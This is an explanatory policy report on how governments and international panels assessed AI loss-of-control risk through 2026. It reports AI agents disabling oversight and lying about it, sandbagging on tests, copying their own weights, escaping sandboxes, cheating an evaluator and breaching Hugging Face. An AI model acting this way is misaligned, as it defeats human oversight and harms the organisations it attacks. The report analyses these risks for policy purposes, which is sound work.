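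*The Economist* quoted the remark accurately, but social media users repeated it without its context over the following weekend, according to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Many readers concluded that an AI system had attacked the NSA, but Warner had been arguing that developers should have to let the government test their most advanced models before release. Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, but the NSA was one of the vetted partners with access to it through a programme called Project Glasswing.

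The accounts agree on that much, but differ on what Mythos did. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* describes a controlled exercise, and reports that US officials later clarified that the model had quickly found flaws in the systems but had not exploited them. If the officials are right, "broke into" was the wrong phrase, because an attacker who has found a flaw must still write code that exploits it, get that code onto the system, and avoid being noticed and thrown out. A foreign attacker would also need a way to reach the classified networks, which the government usually keeps separate from the internet.

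"Almost all" is just as uncertain. Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* took it to mean nearly all the classified systems the NSA and Cyber Command manage. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* took it to mean nearly all those the NSA tested the model on. If the testers chose ten systems and Mythos found flaws in nine, the second reading is true but the first could be badly wrong, especially if the testers started with systems they already suspected were weak.

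The same outlet noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim. The public therefore has only a senator's memory of a private conversation with a general, and a correction from officials whom TechRadar doesn't name in its summary. Warner is a better witness than most because he sees classified material and would face consequences for misquoting the head of the NSA at a public hearing. But he was also arguing for a law, and the most dramatic version of the story best supported his case.

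The weaker version would still be important. Warner's comparison with weeks suggests that skilled people could have found many of the same flaws, but much more slowly. That is a good reason for the NSA to use the model, since it can fix what it finds, and to worry about anyone else who gets a similar one. Results outside government make the weaker version easy to believe. TechRadar reports that Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) and others had confirmed how powerful Mythos was, and that testers had found thousands of critical bugs within weeks.

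A declassified summary could settle most of this without revealing much. It would need to include how many systems the NSA tested, what access the model had at the start, how much help people gave it, and whether it broke into any of them or only listed their flaws. A human team's results on the same systems would also help.

The day after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though it did not officially give the general's account as its reason. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says that the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as only a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The department and Anthropic then negotiated privately for eighteen days, and some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Warner, who had wanted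 the government to test models before their release, complained that the process was opaque and had raised serious doubts about the strategy behind it.

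## What have many governments together, and other states, concluded?

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to a shared scientific view of AI's dangers. It has never predicted a loss of control or put a probability on one. But it did find that between its first edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, AI systems got better at several things they would need to do to escape control. The United States stopped backing the report over the same period. The European Union and China both added loss of control to their own codes and guidance in 2025, though France's AI commission had given it little weight in 2024.

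### Who writes it, and who can change it

The governments that met at Bletchley Park asked for the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned it and AISI runs the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition, and he led a writing team of more than 30 people for the second.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. A full draft then goes to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The nominees can be scientists rather than diplomats. For example, the Australian government sent Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency. The company reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have a stake in the result.

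The writers take up comments "where appropriate", in the words of the 2026 edition, so no government or company can veto a sentence. The UN's climate panel has a stricter procedure, in which governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. On disputed questions, the writers describe the competing positions and cite papers for each, rather than voting. The report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any government, any adviser or even Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it.

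The report makes no policy recommendations. On loss of control, it leaves governments to choose between keeping AI systems out of critical infrastructure, which gives up some benefits, and letting them in, which is dangerous if safeguards fail. Two governments that accept the same evidence about cyberattacks may want opposite laws, so leaving out recommendations makes the report easier to support, but it also lets a government welcome the report without acting on it.

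### Which governments backed it?

Thirty countries, including the United States and China, backed the first edition, Newsday reported in January 2025. For the second, 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated panel members. The common description of "over 30 countries" counts the three organisations as countries. The 29 included China but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to sign the final version.

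The officials did not say whether they objected to the content. A general retreat from international agreements seems the more likely reason, because the report binds nobody and the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The administration had also been hostile to the subject for a year. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* In June 2026 the administration rejected the idea of a global governance framework altogether, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

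The American absence has limited significance, because nominating a panel member never committed a government to the findings, and American academics and companies still took part. It is awkward mainly because the United States declined to sign the report despite being the government best placed to act on it, since most of the leading developers are American.

### How the loss-of-control chapter changed

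The first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May 2024. It called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious", found little research on the question, and warned that expert opinion could offer guidance but not replace research.

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described loss of control as a set of "hypothetical future scenarios" in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. For this to happen, some future systems would need abilities well beyond those of existing ones and would have to use them to undermine control, either by design or because of a technical fault. Researchers had seen only "modest" progress towards such abilities since May 2024. Some experts thought the scenarios implausible, some thought them likely, and others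 thought them modestly likely but worth attention because the harm would be so severe.

Bengio's team soon found a yearly report too slow, and in October 2025 it issued the first of two short updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). New training methods had produced systems that reasoned step by step and worked alone for longer, which also made them harder to oversee. The second update, in November, found that it was often uncertain how well existing safeguards prevented harm.

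The 2026 edition added a third condition, an environment that gives the system an opportunity. For example, an agent that can rent cloud computers has options that a customer service chatbot lacks. The edition also listed the abilities an AI system would probably need and noted that experts disagreed about the exact combination. The table covers the main abilities.

| Ability | What researchers had observed | What was still missing |
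| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceiving people and evading oversight | models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight, then made false statements about it | the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught |
| Recognising tests | leading models regularly identified test prompts, and some scored lower when told that a high score would restrict their release | consistent use of this ability outside experiments |
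| Carrying out long plans alone | agents reliably finished some coding tasks that take a person half an hour | agents lost track of longer tasks and coped badly with surprises |
| Surviving a shutdown | one model copied what researchers had told it were its own weights to a new server | models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers |

These experiments are better evidence than the writing study that British officials cited in 2023, because the models did some of the things that would matter in a loss of control. But the experiments are still fairly weak evidence about what a model would do unprompted, since telling a system to succeed "at all costs" comes close to asking it to ignore the rules.

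The assessment concluded that existing AI systems did not pose an immediate risk of humans losing control of them, and that nobody could yet tell whether the early signs would grow into one. Sceptics thought that AI would never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others thought outcomes as bad as human extinction were plausible.

The main weakness of this conclusion was that it would soon be out of date. The report said that the length of task an agent can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, going from half an hour to an eight-hour working day takes four doublings, or 28 months. If the doubling time is four months, it takes only 16. By December 2026, ten months after publication, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The long plans in the table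 were no longer a distant prospect, although finishing such tasks often is a lower standard than finishing them reliably.

### What a consensus gains and loses

Gladstone could print what an anonymous employee said about security at a lab, whereas Bengio's team would have had to wait for published evidence before making a similar claim. That requirement makes it much harder to blame the report's conclusions on one small group's contacts, and the presence of both Chinese and Western nominees makes it difficult to dismiss the report as one country's propaganda.

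The treatment of disagreement is less satisfactory. The sentence "expert opinion varies greatly" would be true whether few or most experts were alarmed. If 10 out of 100 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other 90 put it at 0.1%, the average would be about 5%. If the group sizes were reversed, it would be about 45%. An average would not show who is right, but officials could at least see whether the alarmed experts were a fringe or a majority. The 2026 edition drew on new forecasts of AI capabilities, so a similar exercise for loss of control would have been possible.

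Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." Someone who agrees with him could reasonably object that "some experts" believing in extinction only shows what those experts believe, and that repeating the belief in a scientific report makes it seem more respectable. The report includes the scenarios because the possible harm is extreme and preparation may take years. Those reasons justify a chapter, but they don't make the scenarios any more likely.

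The report's chairman, Yoshua Bengio, is the most prominent person to go further than the report does. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, he said that the council faced an "unprecedented threat" and that companies had no convincing technical solutions. Neither edition of the report makes claims nearly as strong. The difference suggests that the process restrains its chair, which should reassure people who suspect that the report simply repeats Bengio's opinions, though anyone who thinks he is right will see the same restraint as a failure to warn.

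### The breach at Hugging Face

New evidence emerged in July 2026. Over the preceding two months, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on hacking tasks had bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the individual steps. According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

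The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), including two each from the United States and China. They serve as individuals, and Bengio is one of the two chairs. In a preliminary report in July 2026, the panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. Its members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral [presumably unanimous], agreement" with the findings.

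The panel devoted its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to the breach. The brief drew on both companies' disclosures and on an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report gives the same three conditions.

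As usual, the panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations. It found that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, and that the more serious concern was training that leads agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It pointed out that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

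Some experts thought the alarm was misplaced. "Was this really running amok? No," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, explaining that the agent had cheated to complete a task. He is right to correct headlines about a rebellion, but an agent can be misaligned without rebelling, and breaking into another company to pass a test is a fairly clear example of pursuing a goal in a way nobody wanted. OpenAI first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, but its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

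Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to that vocabulary for a different reason. They argue that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour, and neglect the test environment and the managers' decisions, risk helping the company defend itself. They have a point, since OpenAI chose where to run the agents and how closely to watch them. But even when a company is at fault for weak containment, its agents' attempts to get past it can still be worrying.

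### France: the danger of missing out

On 13 March 2024, two days after Gladstone released its warning about extinction, France's AI commission delivered a report with almost the opposite emphasis. The government had set up the commission in September 2023 to advise on national strategy. The economist Philippe Aghion and the technology executive Anne Bouverot led it, and its members included LeCun, then at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral.

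The commission wanted France to stop demonising AI, without idealising it. It worried much more about France losing growth and becoming dependent on foreign companies than about people losing control of the technology. It asked for about €27 billion of public investment over five years. It also gave some attention to risk, and proposed a world AI organisation that would evaluate systems.

The technology did not change in the two days between the reports, but they drew on different people. Gladstone had attracted worried lab employees, while the French commission included people who build AI and one of the best-known sceptics. The State Department had also asked about threats, and the French government about strategy. The French report is therefore good evidence of what France's AI establishment thought in early 2024, but weak evidence that loss of control is unlikely.

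### China: guidance on keeping control

In September 2024, China's main AI standards committee, TC260, warned in its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. A year later, Version 2.0 turned the warning into a governing principle that pairs trustworthy use with preventing loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

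Wang Yingchun, a researcher at a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, called the change a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025). Wang wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Western reports on loss of control rarely mention social stability, a term that in China can include suppressing dissent. The framework also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which British and American officials would call misuse.

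The framework describes in some detail what the Chinese authorities want at each stage of an AI system's life, but it doesn't by itself legally bind developers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that China's internet regulator has held back from issuing new binding rules and keeps its influence by updating this guidance every year.

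### Europe: a risk that companies must assess

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring developers to address loss of control. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as a systemic risk that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act it is based on is law. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's list of possible causes, which includes deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

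In May 2025 the Commission also sought outside help through a tender that *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts at €9,080,000, split into six lots, one of them for loss of control. Contractors would hold workshops with the EU's AI Office to work out how the harm might happen, write scenarios, and set thresholds for concern. They would also build evaluation tools "private to the Commission", according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender. Keeping the tools private should make the tests harder to game.

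An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million, which is little money for a problem that the leading labs haven't solved. The AI Office had more than 40 people in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But their findings could have consequences, because the AI Act lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict the availability of its model. Neither international panel has that power.

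### Do they describe the same danger?

The assessments' definitions of loss of control overlap, but they differ on what counts. The breach at Hugging Face is a useful test case because OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions for a while before people stopped them.

| Document | What counts as loss of control | Would the breach count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | no |
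| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | no |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | arguably |
| China's framework, 2025 | AI does not remain under human control | arguably |
| UN panel's brief, 2026 | people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | probably, for a time |

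The UN panel called the breach a warning of one possible route to loss of control, which was more cautious than its definition required. The International AI Safety Report's 2026 chapter is narrower in another way, because it covers only the active route, while a chapter on human autonomy covers gradual over-reliance on AI.

On the most severe risks, the Chinese, European and international texts describe the same danger, a capable system that deceives people, resists correction and can't be shut down. This agreement is notable because these governments agree on little else, but it hasn't produced common rules. In September 2026, President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*), while China was open to international oversight within the UN (The Irish Times, 2026, *Are global controls needed for AI?*).

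The narrow definition suits scientists who want to keep an extreme scenario separate from ordinary malfunctions, but it would work badly for a regulator. A company that had to report only irreversible losses of control would have had nothing to report about Hugging Face, and its first report would come too late for anyone to do much about the loss of control.

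## Does Britain plan for AI loss of control as a national emergency?

Britain does not yet plan for AI loss of control the way it plans for pandemics or power cuts. The National Risk Register, its public list of national emergencies, treats AI as a slow-moving problem and gives it no score. Officials have kept a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios. In October 2026, after AI agents had escaped from several tests, ministers said they would prepare for serious incidents involving agents and might strengthen the law. By early December they had promised money and started planning, but had created no new legal duty.

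### How a risk gets onto the register

Every risk on the register has an owner, a department or other public body that scores its likelihood and impact, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The owner must base each risk's reasonable worst-case scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, good data or historical precedent. Guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry explains that officials want a worst case for every risk so that they don't compare the worst version of one with the best version of another. Panels of experts from industry, universities and charities then challenge the assessment. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the international order.

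Only acute risks go through this process. Answering a question about tipping points, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis defined them as "discrete events requiring an emergency response" that are likely within two to five years (Jarvis 2025, *Climate Change*). Chronic risks are continuous problems that wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance. Chronic risks get no likelihood score, but the owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks could make the acute ones worse.

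The chronic category suits passive loss of control but not the active kind. An agent that escapes from a test on Friday and is disrupting hospitals by Sunday would create an emergency, even if the technology behind it developed slowly.

### AI in the registers, 2023–2026

| Document | Where AI appears | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Risk Register, 2023 | a chronic risk, outside the matrix | no entry or score |
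| National Risk Register, January 2025 | a chronic risk, outside the matrix | no entry or score |
| *Chronic Risks Analysis*, July 2025 | one of 26 chronic risks | not named in the AI chapter |
| Science department's AI risk register, in use by February 2026 | the whole register | scenarios included, no published score |
| National Risk Register, July 2026 | a chronic risk that makes cyberattacks worse | not among the headline risks, no score for AI |

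The 2023 and 2025 editions each covered 89 risks in nine themes. Since the 2025 edition, officials can update a risk whenever the evidence improves, as BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) explains. They need not wait for the next edition to add a new danger.

In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis replied that the government kept all its risks under review, that the 2025 register already treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the AI risk register of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) included such scenarios. He did not promise to add them to the national register.

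The next edition came out on 14 July with 95 risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new ones, including interference in elections, "digital resilience failure", and cyberattacks on data centres, water systems and the police. The government added the cyber entries partly because AI makes attacks faster and easier to launch. Loss of control was not among the announced additions or in the accompanying guide's list of the most significant risks.

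Uncertainty alone can't explain the omission, because officials could have given loss of control as wide a range as they gave a digital outage. They put the likelihood of an outage anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

A scenario is also easy to imagine. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test, copies itself to rented servers in three countries, and knocks out hospital booking systems while it looks for more computing power. The developer needs ten days to find every copy. Planners could ask who would warn the hospitals, who would call the server companies, and how long the hospitals could manage on paper.

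The likelihood score would depend heavily on whom officials asked. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an Australian commentary, put the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 10–20%. On Britain's likelihood scale, that would score 4 out of 5, the same as a pandemic. The sceptics in Lohn's example would give extinction through AI a score of 1. But a brief loss of control is much more likely than extinction, so planners have good reason to specify the event before arguing about its score.

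Britain's planning for consequences that different emergencies share would cover part of a loss-of-control emergency, since a hospital without computers needs the same paper forms whether the cause was a criminal, a faulty update or an escaped AI agent. But responding to the cause would require a specific plan, because police can't arrest an agent, and restoring a hospital's computers is of limited use if copies of the agent are still running elsewhere.

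### The chronic risks analysis

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* was meant to cover the slower dangers that the register leaves out. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how the risks might affect one another. They didn't assign probabilities because they thought these worked less well for long-lasting problems that affect whole systems.

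The four-page chapter on AI concentrates on frontier models. It covers biased decisions, job losses, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and an international arms race, and mentions that frontier AI might help someone design a biological weapon. It warns that progress could outpace safety measures, but does not mention that people might lose control of an AI system.

This is odd because one of the two bodies behind the analysis wrote in 2023 that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from AI. The chapter cites that paper, but only as evidence that AI can pass exams and create text and images. Perhaps the analysts thought the scenario too speculative for a handbook aimed at businesses and local planners. Even so, passive loss of control is almost a textbook example of a chronic risk, and a company deciding how much work to hand over to AI could have used the warning.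 The government plans another edition before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029.

### The Central AI Risk Function

DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The House of Lords Library says it works with AISI to coordinate efforts to make AI risks, including loss of control, less likely and less harmful. Coordination matters because AISI understands the models, the National Cyber Security Centre understands intrusions, and other departments are responsible for hospitals and power stations.

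The department's AI risk register covers national security, defence, the economy and society. It lets officials study loss of control without first fitting it into the national register's format. But it has no public edition, so a hospital manager or a local emergency planner can't use it to prepare, and outsiders can't check whether the scenarios are any good.

By September 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, was working from the Cabinet Office, which also coordinates the national register. Having both subjects in one department should make it easier to move a scenario from the specialist list to the national one.

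### What RAND Europe recommended

The government-commissioned RAND Europe study published on 30 July 2025 is the closest thing Britain has to a public plan for a loss-of-control emergency. It recommends a shared definition of loss of control. Without one, a company could sincerely believe it had nothing to report while officials believed they were facing an emergency. The table compares the study's main recommendations, as the House of Lords Library summarises them, with what the government had done by early December 2026.

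| Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting an incident | ministers use a short working definition; no agreed criteria announced |
| Developers set out when and how to escalate a problem | no British legal duty specific to AI |
| Governments consider mandatory reporting | under consideration since October |
| Create disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers in AI companies | not part of the October measures |
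| Developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system | official security advice, but no AI-specific duty |
| Developers, researchers and safety institutes put safety and alignment first | AISI already worked on both control and alignment |

Reporting has made the most progress and is probably the most useful place to start, since officials can't help contain an escape they don't know about. Whistleblower protection has been neglected by comparison, but the two would work better together because an engineer may know about an escape days before the company's lawyers agree on what to disclose.

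Containment also involves companies that don't make AI. An escaped agent has to run on somebody's computers, and the owner may be the only one able to switch it off. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has proposed making cloud providers liable for escaped systems on their hardware. That would give them a reason to look for escaped agents, though a small provider might struggle to tell one from a customer's ordinary software.

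### Before the incidents

On 8 January 2026 the House of Lords held a short debate on a question from Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, about how ministers would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. He quoted the MI5 warning of the previous October. Such debates end without a vote, so the government did not have to commit itself. Narayan had recently said that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention".

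In March Narayan told Parliament that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress in AI that could transform society and national security. In June the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an updated set of five scenarios. In the most dramatic one, AI takes off, the economy grows strongly, many people lose their jobs and there are "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Like its 2023 predecessor, the document was not a statement of policy.

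Ministers had warnings from scenarios, a specialist register and a commissioned study, but they had not told the public what would happen if an AI system escaped human control.

### The summer of 2026

The breach at Hugging Face became public in July. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about it on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what companies had to report, whether the reporting rules were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

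Three days later the government made a written statement to Parliament. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, described incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had reported. In each case people had given an agent a task and left it alone for hours or days. Between them, the agents:

- got around technical controls, in one case by using a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment;
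- reached real systems that they were not supposed to touch;
- set up their own channels to coordinate, in one case among hundreds of agents over several days;
- tried to get people to act for them, for instance by uploading malicious code.

Three hundred AI agents working without a break for three days would do 900 days of work, or almost two and a half years' worth. An office that took a weekend to notice them would have missed a lot of that activity.

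Narayan also gave reasons not to panic. Every incident began in a test or development environment. Some developers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, and AISI had intentionally given its agents internet access. Some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told that they were in a simulation, and kept acting on that premise after they had reached the real internet. An agent that attacks a real company because it mistakenly treats the company as fictional is not deliberately defying anyone, although the company still has to repair the damage.

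The statement says that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, and that every organisation affected had met its own country's cybersecurity standards. These claims can both be true if the first is about the people running the agents and the second is about their victims. In that case, stricter standards for hospitals and power companies would address only part of the problem, because the failures began with the people who were supposed to contain the agents.

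AISI, a public body whose job is to study these dangers, also lost track of what its agents were doing, which makes it harder to blame all such failures on commercial haste. It stopped the work, investigated, published the results and began to tighten internet access and monitor its tests in real time.

Narayan pointed to £115 million in the Defence Investment Plan, shared between a programme on AI and biosecurity and another to build a government capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. The incident programme therefore gets only part of the money. The government had set aside about £1 billion for health protection under its pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, in total about 25 times the £115 million. Laboratories and medical supplies are expensive, so the right sum for AI may well be much smaller.

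### The October measures

In September an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a non-public Medicare statistics portal led Australia to launch an urgent review (Sandle, 2026, *Australia’s Medicare AI incident exposes growing challenge of controlling autonomous agents*). The Australian prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to disclose the intrusion. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said a similar incident in Britain was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

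The same day, the government announced a set of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It would extend two pilots in which frontier AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. The other measures were less definite:

- officials would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses;
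- ministers would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to protect essential services from AI risks;
- AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to a major incident involving agents, which might spread faster and further than the emergencies that governments are used to.

The announcement named "AI loss of control risk" as one of the dangers that a stronger bill might address, and described it as autonomous systems evading human oversight. This definition is much looser than the International AI Safety Report's and would cover the Hugging Face breach. The looser definition is useful for planning because officials can learn from small escapes before they face a large one.

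Near-miss reports could also help with the problem of scoring. Suppose that companies report 40 escapes a year and that one escape in 200 causes a national emergency. Britain should then expect 0.2 emergencies a year, or one every five years, and the chance of at least one in a five-year period is

1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%,

which would get the highest likelihood score. If only one escape in 10,000 goes that badly, the chance is about 2% and the score is 3. The number of escapes doesn't reveal which ratio is right, but detailed reports would show how close each one came and what stopped it. Even good records would date quickly, since next year's agents may be better at escaping.

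The bill is a convenient place for new rules because it already exists, but it may not be the right one. It mainly requires essential services such as health, energy and transport to manage cyber threats. A hospital can report an unknown agent in its network, but only the developer can report that an agent has escaped from a test and hasn't yet been found. Unless the reporting rules cover developers, the earliest and most useful warnings will go unreported.

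Narayan told AI companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. This is sensible, but a rule about release would not have stopped the summer's agents, which caused trouble during testing and development.

### The law that hasn't arrived

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and repeated the promise in that year's King's Speech. In March 2025 a minister said a public consultation would follow "in due course". By June the government had reportedly dropped a short bill in favour of a broader one in the next parliamentary session. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was thinking about specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill".

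The incidents revived the question of whether to pass new AI laws. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, according to Business Quarter. That month the chair of the Commons business committee, Liam Byrne, also wrote to Narayan about AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left open whether it would legislate. Ministers still had not committed to new AI laws on 1 December, as Khan (2026) complained in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*.

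Waiting to legislate has some advantages, since a law written in 2024 might have relied on a compute threshold that is already out of date, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill can probably introduce reporting rules sooner than a new bill could. But many of the proposed powers don't depend on predicting the technology. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wants compulsory testing before deployment and regulators who can intervene when a model poses a serious risk. ControlAI, a campaign group supported by more than 100 parliamentarians, wants a ban on superintelligence, which is a far bigger step, and this summer's escapes are not a strong enough argument for it.

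In 2023 the Institute for Government urged ministers to prepare for AI's effects at home. Its *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026) was still listing what they needed to do.

### Did the assessments or the incidents move ministers?

The timing suggests that incidents influenced ministers more than warnings and recommendations did. RAND Europe recommended in July 2025 that governments consider mandatory reporting. British ministers did not announce that they were considering it until more than fourteen months later, about three months after the Hugging Face breach became public. The July 2026 register did not feature loss of control prominently, even though MI5 had warned about it, the Lords had debated it and an MP had specifically asked for its inclusion. When Narayan made the case for action in October, he cited Australia's experience.

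Britain also changed prime minister that summer, which could explain the new urgency, though Andy Burnham does not seem to have arrived with a plan for AI. According to Khan, he has said that he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for it. By late November the causes were even harder to separate, because the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham within days of the news that attackers, probably using AI, had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) quotes him warning MPs of a "tipping point" after both the letter and the news.

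The assessments probably influenced what ministers did more than when they did it. When the agents escaped, Britain already had an institute that understood them, a team to coordinate departments, and a study that recommended considering mandatory reporting. The earlier work may also have contributed to the £115 million, because governments rarely write a defence investment plan in a single summer. But the assessments had not persuaded ministers to give companies and hospitals instructions before an agent escaped.

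## What changed once governments tested the models themselves?

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced a public body to test frontier AI models. Government staff could now give a model a task and record what it did, so officials no longer relied entirely on interviews, published papers and what companies told them. By December 2026 the tests had shown a rapid rise in abilities that a hacker, or an AI system escaping human control, would need. The tests are much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Even so, on 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs the conclusion of a letter from the directors of AISI while calling for an international agreement.

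### Two institutes

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating, and Sunak announced the institute at Bletchley Park that November. The companies AISI would test had therefore helped convince the government that it was needed.

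The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and told it to focus on risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and to leave out bias and free speech. Loss of control remained part of its work. In a letter to Parliament that year, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

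AISI advertises priority access to leading models, but no law obliges a developer to grant it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described a second refusal by Anthropic and reported that OpenAI might also withhold models. OpenAI did cooperate with the tests that AISI published in December, which involved switching off a model's safeguards, something an ordinary customer can't do. But because companies can refuse tests, they have some control over what the public learns about their models.

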